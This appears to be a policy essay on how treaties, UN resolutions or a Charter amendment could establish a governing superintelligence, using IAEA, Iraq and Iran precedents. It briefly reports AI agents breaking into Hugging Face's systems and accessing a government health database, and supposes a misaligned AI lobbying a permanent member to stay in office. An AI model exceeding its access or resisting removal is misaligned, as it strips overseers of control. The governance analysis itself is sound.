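Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly inspected its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. During the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme at other sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. The accounts for the declared material looked sound because they did not cover most of the secret work.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light after the country lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to give up the programme and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iraq in non-compliance in July. By 1998 the IAEA had, as far as it could tell, dismantled the programme. It had also drawn up the Additional Protocol to give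 inspectors a better chance of finding undeclared sites in other countries.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, and later searches found no revived programme. Intrusive inspection had therefore worked, but only on a defeated country, and its correct findings did not stop the strongest state from invading.

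### Iran

The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions when Iran refused to halt some of its nuclear work. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the sanctions returned in 2025 after efforts to restore the deal failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

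On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* recounts. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the campaign. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of Israel's first attack, and they still have not seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

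Iran suspended cooperation later that June. A second war began in February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum to end it, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but they did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely.

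Murphy (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026) reported on 19 November that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspectors could not return until the agency condemned the attacks (Rahman, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, 2026).

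Western governments reply that no technical obstacle prevents access and that Iran has a legal duty to grant it. But in 1946 the Soviets feared that inspection would prepare the way for an attack, and Iran may fear the same because Israel struck the day after the Board's vote, though the timing doesn't prove that the vote caused the strike. A charter that relied on inspections would have to offer some protection to the states being inspected.

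### What carries over to AI

In 2023 several academics, companies and states called for an "IAEA for AI", as did the Pope and the UN Secretary-General. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers three common objections: that governments disagree about the risk, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA failed. The IAEA's record is mixed, but better than the cases of Iraq and Iran suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. It is hard to say how much of this is due to inspections, because alliances and the cost of a bomb also held states back.

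Although AI is software, training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware. If past trends continue, the largest training runs of 2030 will need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips. Inspectors can find a site that large, and an authority could control the concentrated supply of chips much as the Baruch Plan would have controlled uranium mines. The rule from 1946 would also carry over well. If only an international body could lawfully run datacentres above a certain size, any other datacentre that large would be a violation, and nobody would have to establish what it was computing. But the failure of Groves's uranium monopoly shows that a determined state can find another supply.

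The IAEA's exchange of help for inspection might also be a useful precedent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats this exchange as a model. A charter could similarly offer AI services to states that open their datacentres to inspectors. Fear of catastrophe is only a partial parallel. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts the unified response to Hiroshima with today's lack of consensus about AI risk.

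Material accounting stops working once a model exists. Stealing two kilograms of uranium leaves a plant two kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors also have no equivalent of an enrichment measurement for what a model can do. While governments controlled early nuclear technology, private companies build most advanced AI and have already spread it through the economy, so an agreement between states would have to apply to firms that never signed it.

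Timing may matter even more. When the IAEA was founded in 1957, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had nuclear weapons, and the agency did not take them away. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later let five states keep theirs, three other nuclear-armed states never joined, and North Korea left. This late and unequal arrangement was tolerable partly because, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate. AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. If one state already had a superintelligence, an authority created afterwards might have nothing to bargain with.

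The IAEA is therefore a precedent for the inspectors a charter would need, but not for a body that gives states orders. The Atomic Development Authority would have come closer to such a body, but it would still have been an organisation of people who ran machines. Its member states could have withdrawn their staff or seized its plants. A governing AI would be both the authority and the dangerous technology. Spreading its datacentres among many countries would not reproduce the balance that Lilienthal's group wanted, because each site might hold a complete copy of the system. A state that seized a site and learned to retrain the system would have its own superintelligence.

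## Choosing the forum and the legal instrument

The Baruch Plan had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, while the IAEA's Statute needed only a conference of willing states and eighteen ratifications. Supporters of a charter for a governing superintelligence would face a similar choice, which would determine who could block the charter and whom it would bind.

Under either a treaty or a United Nations mandate, states would have to decide who would legally hold the authority. States and organisations of states can hold powers under a treaty, but international law does not recognise an AI as a legal person. The charter would probably have to create an organisation and provide that the AI's rulings count as the organisation's decisions. The organisation would then own the datacentres, sign contracts and be legally responsible for any damage the AI caused.

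| Instrument | Who can start it | Who can block it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty, open to others | Either government | Either government, or 34 US senators | The two, and any state that joins | Either one withdraws |
| Treaty among a small founding group | Any willing states | Each founder, by staying out | Founders and later members | Withdrawals, or an expiry date |
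| UN-sponsored conference | A majority in the General Assembly | Nobody alone, unless the conference requires consensus | States that ratify | States withdraw one by one |
| New organisation linked to the UN | Any willing states | Outsiders can block only the UN link | Its members | Members withdraw or dissolve it |
| General Assembly resolution | Any UN member | More than a third of those voting, on important questions | The UN itself, but no state | A new resolution |
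| Security Council resolution | Any Council member | Any permanent member, or seven members who withhold their votes | All UN members, under Chapter VII | An expiry date, or a new resolution that no permanent member vetoes |
| UN Charter amendment | Any UN member | Any permanent member, or 65 states | All UN members, including opponents | Another amendment |

Willing states can create some legal instruments by themselves, but these bind only the states that agree to them. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto the two instruments that bind every UN member.

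### Treaties between willing states

A charter between the United States and China would cover most of the world's advanced computing and have the fewest negotiators. It would not bind France or the United Arab Emirates unless they joined, and it would depend on both parties staying in. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after giving notice, although that treaty had no end date.

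A small founding group can give a shared institution substantial power. In 1952 France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries put their coal and steel industries, which they would have needed to fight each other, under a High Authority whose decisions bound companies directly. The treaty ran for its planned fifty years. But a court could annul the High Authority's decisions, and the six governments were already on the same side in the Cold War. A group of American allies could copy the design for AI, but China would probably see the result as a rival bloc with a superintelligence.

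A UN-sponsored conference is open to every state, so a majority can write a treaty without the states that matter most. In 2016 the General Assembly called a conference to ban nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states stayed away. The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 by 122 votes to one. The treaty entered into force in 2021, but it binds no state that has nuclear weapons.

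States can also found a new organisation with its own statute and then link it to the UN. The link can extend the organisation's reach to states that have not joined it. Sudan never ratified the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, but the Security Council could refer the crimes in Darfur to the court in 2005 because the court's statute allows such referrals.

China has used this form for its World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founders, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement in Shanghai in July, with the UN Secretary-General present. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, a statement of principle that gives the UN no control over the organisation. China's legislature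 ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) notes that the organisation had 38 founding members by then, and that China was the first of them to approve the agreement.

China ratified the organisation's founding agreement about sixteen months after proposing the organisation, which shows how fast willing states can move when an agreement imposes few obligations. The organisation exists to promote cooperation, so its members would have to rewrite the agreement before the organisation could host a governing AI. The United States would then have to accept the authority of a body that China proposed and hosts.

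### What a General Assembly resolution can do

The General Assembly can only make recommendations to states, so it cannot give an AI binding authority over them. Even if every member voted for a resolution appointing a governing AI, each could still lawfully disobey the AI's orders.

The General Assembly has stronger powers over the UN itself. In 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the Assembly had to honor the awards of a tribunal it had created for disputes with UN staff, even though the Assembly had no judicial powers of its own. By the same reasoning, the Assembly could arguably let an AI decide staff grievances or some other internal matter. This might be a useful trial, but it would not give the AI any authority over governments.

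Supporters might hope to get around a Security Council veto with the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the Assembly adopted in 1950 after Soviet vetoes had blocked the Council over Korea. It works as follows:

1. The Council fails to act on an apparent threat to peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression because its permanent members disagree.
2. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, call an emergency special session of the Assembly. No state has a veto over the call.
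3. The Assembly meets within 24 hours and can recommend collective measures. For a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, these can include armed force.

The procedure lets the General Assembly speak for the UN in place of the Security Council, but it doesn't make the Assembly's recommendations binding. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action over Suez, the Assembly created a peacekeeping force, which entered Egypt with Egypt's consent. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to five to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

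A secret datacentre would probably count as a threat to peace at most, so the resolution would not allow the Assembly even to recommend force against it. The Assembly could still recommend that states stop selling chips to the country responsible. Only a few countries produce the chips, so the recommendation could have real effects if those countries followed it. They could stop sales without the Assembly, but a large vote would make doing so easier to justify.

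### Amending the UN Charter

An amendment to the UN Charter would be the most complete legal basis for a governing AI. It would bind every UN member, including those that voted against it. It could also place the AI above, beside or below the Security Council and set rules for when the two disagree. An ordinary treaty cannot settle such conflicts, because under Article 103 members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other agreement. If a treaty created the AI, the Council could order states to disregard one of the AI's rulings, and the Council's order would prevail.

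Under Article 108, two-thirds of the Assembly's members, currently 129 states, must first adopt the amendment. Two-thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109 also allows a general conference to review the UN Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. But the conference's proposals need the same ratifications, so any permanent member can still block them by refusing to ratify. In 1955 the Assembly decided in principle to hold a review conference at an appropriate time, but it has never held one.

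In December 1963 the UN General Assembly voted to amend the Charter to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and the United States and Britain abstained, but all four ratified it within two years. A permanent member's initial opposition therefore doesn't always last. But that amendment left every veto intact. Each amendment so far has changed the size of a body or the number of votes needed for a decision, and none has created a new authority over the five permanent members. An amendment giving a governing AI power over them would require each of the five to ratify the loss of its own privileged position.

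The UN Charter also has no withdrawal clause, so it is unclear how a state could leave. At the founding conference in 1945, however, governments agreed on a statement that the UN would not compel a member to remain if an amendment changed its rights and obligations without its agreement and it could not accept the change. A state that lost the vote on an amendment creating a governing AI could cite that statement, leave the UN, and become a holdout.

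### Three designs for a treaty

The two most detailed texts are drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Both would forbid the superintelligence that a charter would create, but they are worth comparing because they distribute power very differently.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a structure like that of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, would set policy and adopt the budget. A 15-seat executive council would approve inspections and appoint a director-general, who would run a technical secretariat. The five permanent members of the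 UN Security Council would each have a seat on the executive council but no veto. A majority could therefore order an inspection of an American datacentre over American objections, though the United States would have a say in who the inspectors were. Every party would have to accept any amendment to the main text.

The later draft drops the conference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) starts with an executive council of two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body below it. Other countries can join the agreement, but they get no seat on the council unless the negotiations give them one. Even a medium-sized training run would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector,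 both physically present. Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects who holds power over AI, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve each change.

The US–China draft seems more likely to attract the two states whose participation is essential, since neither could be outvoted. But it would give the other members little reason to feel that the agreement was theirs, and it would stop working whenever the United States and China quarrelled. The earlier draft could keep working through such a quarrel, provided both states remained members.

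To turn either text into a charter, drafters would have to replace Article I, which forbids parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, and add all the provisions on what the AI may decide. They could keep much of the rest. Both drafts require states to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) and open it to monitoring. Both also require new chips to be tracked from the factory, and treat unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A charter would need all of these provisions to prevent a rival system from emerging.

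A ban could also later become the charter for a governing AI. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions might include a globally monitored AI project. Under the earlier draft, a single state could insist on keeping the ban. The later draft, as MIRI's *Summary* explains, has the executive council approve fundamental changes by consensus, so the United States and China could agree between themselves to replace the ban with a governing AI. A country that had joined to prevent superintelligence could leave only after twelve months' notice, during which the council could ensure it kept no capacity to build one. A country that joins such an agreement should therefore ask for a vote on any change to the agreement's basic purpose.

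A third option is a UN framework convention, which sets out goals and institutions and leaves the difficult obligations to protocols that states negotiate and ratify later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little of its members beyond cooperation to protect the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 with limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. A two-thirds vote of the Protocol's members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds the members that voted against it. The climate convention of 1992 is a less encouraging precedent. Its Kyoto Protocol took another five years to negotiate, and the United States never ratified it.

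In 2025 an expert panel for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents, proposed a framework convention on AGI. The panel's report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, envisages different levels of international action for different levels of risk and recommends studying whether to create a UN agency for AGI, but it does not propose giving an AI authority over anything.

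A convention could be adapted to grant an AI authority in steps. The main text might establish only that an AI can hold defined powers under human supervision, and each protocol would then grant one power to the AI in the states that accept it. Governments could see how the AI handled a minor task before they trusted it with a major one. This approach suits a technology that develops slowly. If superintelligence arrived two years after the convention, there might be institutions and annual meetings but no protocol granting the AI any authority.

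### The UN's existing AI bodies

The UN has two bodies for AI, and neither can make rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other groups together each year for up to two days. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters, which would probably exclude an AI with the power to order a datacentre closed by force.

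The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote in August 2025, but when it approved the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against them (AP, 2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It produced an 18-page summary by its two chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the basic difficulty: including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

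In late November an Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft that affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with the United States and the European Union among its critics. Several opponents objected mainly to procedure, so the vote isn't a reliable measure of support for global rules. But the draft would have fallen 12 votes short of the two-thirds majority that the Assembly needs for important questions, even though it would not have required any state to give up power.

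Neither body could host a negotiation under its present terms. The Panel consists of individuals who can't commit their governments, and the Dialogue has authority only to discuss. A more realistic role for the Panel could be to supply evidence for a negotiation held elsewhere, as happened with climate change. A scientific panel published its first climate assessment in 1990, and the Assembly then set up a separate committee of governments, which finished the climate convention in about seventeen months.

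The next opportunity to change this begins when the Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs are supposed to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then revise the terms of both bodies. It could also create a negotiating committee at that time, though the current resolution doesn't require this.

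Talks on autonomous weapons are closer to treaty-making. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of governmental experts working towards a binding instrument on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. The group does cover military AI, but it works by consensus, so any participating state can block an agreement. Its purpose is also to limit what machines may decide about the use of force, which makes it an unlikely forum for giving a machine more authority.

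### One mandate, three instruments

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents both want a modest charter. For ten years, a governing AI would keep a register of large datacentres and rule on disputes over whether sites comply with agreed limits. States would have to obey its rulings, but only national authorities could enforce them. Suppose also that everyone else's views stay as they are now.

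A mandate in the form of a US–China treaty would fail first in the US Senate. If the Senate did approve it, the treaty would not cover other countries, so an American company could build its next datacentre in one that had not joined. This gap would probably be fairly small at first, since the US and China had about 90 percent of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues counted in 2025.

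A UN-sponsored conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote unless the participants choose another rule. Countries without large datacentres would have enough votes to add what they wanted to the text, such as free access to advanced models or a share of the chips. Some of these demands would be reasonable, but the two leading powers might leave rather than accept them. The conference could still adopt the treaty without them, as a UN conference did with nuclear weapons, but the AI would then have authority over roughly the remaining 10 percent. A consensus rule would prevent that outcome but let any one country stop the talks.

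A UN Charter amendment could pass the General Assembly and still fail because one of the five permanent members of the Security Council did not ratify it. The United States would need the same Senate vote as for a treaty with China alone, and Russia, France and Britain would also have to ratify. If each country had an independent 70 percent chance of ratifying, the chance of all five ratifying would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, compared with 0.7², or 49 percent, for the United States and China alone. The 70 percent is made up, and governments influence one another, so the real difference may be smaller. But Russia has already objected to letting the Security Council handle AI, and it would have even more reason to object to an AI that could rule on Russian datacentres.

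Of the three, the US–China treaty faces the fewest obstacles between the two presidents' agreement and a working system. Its supporters could then widen it, first by admitting other states and later by asking the Security Council to endorse it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed a similar course. Seven governments and the European Union negotiated it, and the Council endorsed it six days after they finished. The endorsement gave the deal a standing in the UN that its negotiators could not have given it, but it did not stop the United States from leaving three years later.

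## Using a Security Council resolution under Chapter VII

In the example of the two presidents, the Security Council would endorse a treaty that others had already negotiated, but it could also create the mandate itself. A resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter can bind all 193 members with the votes of nine governments, and no parliament has to ratify it. An amendment to the Charter would also bind states that opposed it, but only after 129 states had ratified it. Every other route binds only the states that choose to join.

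States agreed to this arrangement only in general terms when they joined the UN. Under Article 24 they accept that the Council acts on their behalf in keeping the peace, and under Article 25 they promise to carry out its decisions. The 178 members without a seat on the Council could therefore have to obey an AI they had no chance to vote on.

### From a finding to a binding order

Before the Security Council can order anything under Chapter VII, it must find under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, that someone has already broken the peace, or that a state has committed aggression. It has interpreted "threat" broadly, finding in 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in Africa threatened international peace and security. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows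 the Council's work, describes such findings as political rather than strictly legal, which gives the Council a lot of latitude. The Council could probably find that a race to build superintelligence, or a system outside human control, threatens the peace.

The Council would have some evidence for an Article 39 finding that AI threatens the peace. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But these incidents did far less harm than an epidemic, so the case for a governing AI would rest mostly on forecasts. The Council can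 be cautious even about a disaster in progress. In 2020 it described COVID-19 only as "likely to endanger" peace, which is weaker than an Article 39 finding.

Article 41 then allows measures short of force. Its examples include interrupting trade and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", a phrase that some lawyers read as covering digital networks. The Council could order every state to stop selling chips to a secret datacentre and to cut it off from the internet.

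If such measures would not be enough, Article 42 allows action by "air, sea, or land forces". The Council has no forces of its own, so it authorises willing states to act, as it did in 1990 against the Iraqi occupation of Kuwait. A governing AI might be able to disable a datacentre through a cyberattack, which involves none of the three kinds of force the article lists. Security Council Report notes an argument that the article's purpose supports a broader reading. Drafters would do better to authorise such attacks expressly than to rely on that argument.

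Article 25 of the United Nations Charter obliges members to comply with measures the Security Council "decides" on, but not with those it only recommends. Article 48 lets the Council require action from all members or only some, so it could direct an order at the few countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, is an awkward case because it has no seat at the UN and the UN treats it as part of China. A state could not object that its datacentres are a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which protects domestic affairs from UN intervention, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

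A state also could not rely on another treaty, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. In 1992 Libya argued that an aviation treaty entitled it to try two Lockerbie bombing suspects in its own courts. The International Court of Justice refused to protect Libya from the Council's demand that it hand them over, because Libya's duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail. If a resolution obliged states to obey a governing AI, the AI's rulings could arguably take the same priority over treaties, even though the Council had never seen them.

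A Chapter VII mandate would have to pass a vote under Article 27. In practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so the mandate could pass even if Russia or China abstained. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully, but this rule does not cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member could veto action against its own secret datacentre.

### How far the Council has stretched its powers

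The UN Charter does not mention criminal courts, but the Security Council created one for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and another for Rwanda in 1994. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial at the first court for crimes in Bosnia, argued that the Council had no power to set it up. The court's Appeals Chamber ruled against him in October 1995, holding that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples and that the Council may choose others as long as they don't involve force.

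Tadić also argued that the Council has no judicial powers and so could not give any to a court. The judges replied that the Council had created the court as a tool for its task of restoring peace, and had not handed over a power of its own. The General Assembly had similarly created a tribunal for UN staff. But the judges insisted that the Council is subject to law and that the court had to guarantee a fair trial.

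Tadić is the best precedent for the claim that the Council can create an institution with powers the Council itself lacks, but it is far from a precedent for a governing AI. The judges ruled on the legality of their own court, so they had an obvious interest in the answer. The court had human judges and jurisdiction over a few crimes in one region, and it closed in 2017.

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council went further by adopting resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. The resolution had no end date and did not concern any particular conflict. Some of its obligations came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had joined at the time. The resolution also set up the Council's counter-terrorism machinery, which was still in use when the Council marked the 25th anniversary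 of the attacks (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required states to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control the materials for making them. It would be a good model for regulating AI companies, because it binds private parties through national law. A similar resolution could make every state license its frontier AI developers, as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio urged at the Council in September 2026. It could also establish the common definition of AI incidents and the shared reporting system that, according to Xinhua, he proposed.

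Some lawyers think the Council exceeded its powers. Matthew Happold, in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003), argued that the Council may respond to specific threats but may not make general law about terrorism. Stefan Talmon, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), accepted that the Council can legislate, but only on a single issue, as far as the threat requires, and in a way that reflects the general will of UN members. During the debate on resolution 1540, India and Pakistan objected to fifteen states legislating for the rest. Pakistan, then a Council member, still voted for the resolution, and resolutions 1373 and 1540 both passed unanimously.

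Talmon's conditions would allow an AI version of resolution 1540, but would be hard to reconcile with a governing AI that has a broad mandate. Resolution 1540 set out what every government had to do, but a governing AI would issue new orders for years after the vote, and no one, including the Council, could know in advance what they would be.

### Whether the Council can delegate to an AI

The Council often lets others use its powers, since it has no army and few staff. In *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security* (1999), Danesh Sarooshi argued that the Council may delegate Chapter VII powers if it keeps overall authority and control, including the ability to change how the recipient uses them. He thought that some powers must stay with the Council, above all the power to determine that a threat exists. On this view, a governing AI could enforce existing limits on datacentres,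 but whenever it discovered a new kind of danger it would have to return to the Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007). In Kosovo, an unexploded NATO bomblet had killed one boy and badly injured his brother, and the NATO-led force had detained Ruzhdi Saramati without trial. Saramati and the boys' family brought complaints against states that had sent troops. The Court decided that it could not hear the cases because the conduct was legally the UN's. It reasoned that the Council, in resolution 1244, had delegated operational command but kept "ultimate authority and control".

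The Court relied on five features of that delegation. A governing AI named directly in a resolution would lack at least one of them:

| Feature of the delegation | AI as the recipient | Human-led body that uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is a state or an international organisation | Missing | Present |
| The Council is able to delegate the power | Yes for enforcement, probably not for finding new threats | The same |
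| The resolution delegates the power expressly and in advance | Easy to arrange | Easy to arrange |
| The resolution defines the aims, roles and means | Difficult, as the AI may find means that nobody foresaw | Easier, if people must approve new means |
| The recipient reports to the Council, which can keep control | Reports are easy, control is doubtful | Depends on whether the people can understand and overrule the AI |

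Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) that states could give an AI the legal personality it lacks but need not, and that they should not do so at present. A corporation is not human either, but people can trace its decisions to other people, whereas an AI's decisions may be opaque even to its makers. If the AI itself were legally responsible, a state it had wronged would have a claim against a defendant with no property, while the AI's makers could disclaim responsibility.

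Supervision is harder. The Council could require monthly reports, but its members might not be able to check what a superintelligence told them. *Behrami* sets a fairly undemanding standard for control, which many lawyers have criticised. In 2011 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, preferred to ask whether an organisation that borrows a state's staff or forces has effective control over the specific conduct. If the same standard applied here, the Council would be very unlikely to meet it with a system that made thousands of decisions between meetings.

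The Council must also be able to take its powers back. It can end a peacekeeping mission because governments can order their soldiers home. It could withdraw an AI's legal authority by resolution, but the system might keep running, or the world's electricity and payments might by then depend on it. Chesterman calls the kill switch "a comfort only while machines remain fallible". On Sarooshi's account, if the Council cannot recall a power, it has given that power away rather than delegated it. If members knew when they voted that they could not recall the AI's powers, the mandate would probably be unlawful from the start.

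### A human-led body as the recipient

The usual legal fix would be to give the mandate to a board of people and treat the AI as the board's tool. The Council can create subsidiary bodies under Article 29, and in resolution 2803 (2025) it authorised a new body, the Board of Peace, to help govern Gaza. This design fits one of Chesterman's options for AI in general, in which an AI could act on behalf of humans but never in its own name, so that a person or organisation would always be liable.

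This solves the problem of legal status and gives the Council people it can question and dismiss, but it does much less for supervision. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 rulings a day and a careful review of one takes four hours. Reviewing them all would take 500 people working eight-hour shifts. A staff of 50 could check one ruling in ten, which might reveal a general bias but would probably miss a single very important ruling. The reviewers would also have to recognise mistakes by a system that reasons better than they do.

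A board could leave routine rulings to the AI and decide the most serious ones itself, starting with the use of force. Portugal's president told the Council in September 2025 that responsibility for force "cannot — and should not — be delegated", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Such a board would have a much stronger legal basis. But the more decisions it made itself, the less the AI would govern, and a state that had hoped for an enforcer free of politics would still be subject to a political committee.

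### Legal limits on the Council

Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, which include the sovereign equality of states and the self-determination of peoples. The Council is also limited by peremptory norms, rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. The International Law Commission concluded in 2022 that even a binding Council resolution creates no obligation if it conflicts with such a norm, and it listed self-determination among them. These limits would raise little difficulty for an AI that inspected datacentres for ten years, but an AI that could permanently overrule elected governments on domestic policy would be much harder to defend.

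No court has general authority to strike down a Council resolution, but courts can refuse to let governments carry one out. In 2001 a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him in 2008 because he could not see or answer the evidence. The court said it was reviewing only EU law, but in practice its ruling left EU members unable to obey the Council without violating his rights. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from the list.

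A company that lost its datacentre on the governing AI's orders could bring the same complaint in Europe. The AI would therefore have to disclose its evidence, give reasons and allow an appeal to someone independent. It could write excellent reasons, but a court would have trouble telling whether they were its real ones. Judicial review also depends on the Council needing national governments to carry out its decisions. If the AI could disable the datacentre without their help, a judgment in the company's favour might have no effect.

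### The veto at both ends

Any permanent member can veto the creation of a mandate or the repeal of one that has no end date. In *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), the lawyer David Caron called the power to block repeal the "reverse veto". For example, the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to relax or end them, but the United States and Britain could block any change, and the main sanctions lasted until 2003.

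The European Court of Human Rights considered this problem in *Behrami*, because the Kosovo mandate continued until the Council decided otherwise. It did not think one permanent member's ability to block termination was enough by itself to show that the Council had lost control. That may be reasonable for a force of soldiers from national armies, but with a governing AI, the reverse veto would let whichever permanent member gained most from the AI's rulings keep it in power. A misaligned AI that wanted to stay in office would need to win over only one of those five governments.

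An expiry date would let a single permanent member end the mandate by vetoing its renewal, instead of preserving it by vetoing its repeal. If each of the five permanent members had an independent 10 percent chance (a figure invented for illustration) of supporting a bad mandate to the end, the chance that at least one would block its repeal would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A good mandate with an expiry date would have the same chance of lapsing if each member had an independent 10 percent chance of turning against it. Expiry seems the better default because losing a useful AI is usually easier to put right than being unable to remove a harmful one.

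The Council could also include a different rule for ending the mandate in the original resolution. Caron suggested changing the required vote so that, for example, any nine members could end the mandate. The 2015 resolution endorsing the Iran nuclear deal had an unusual rule of this kind. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned over Russian and Chinese objections. Such a rule can settle who has legal authority over a governing AI, but someone must still be able to switch the system off.

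### The Council's meetings on AI

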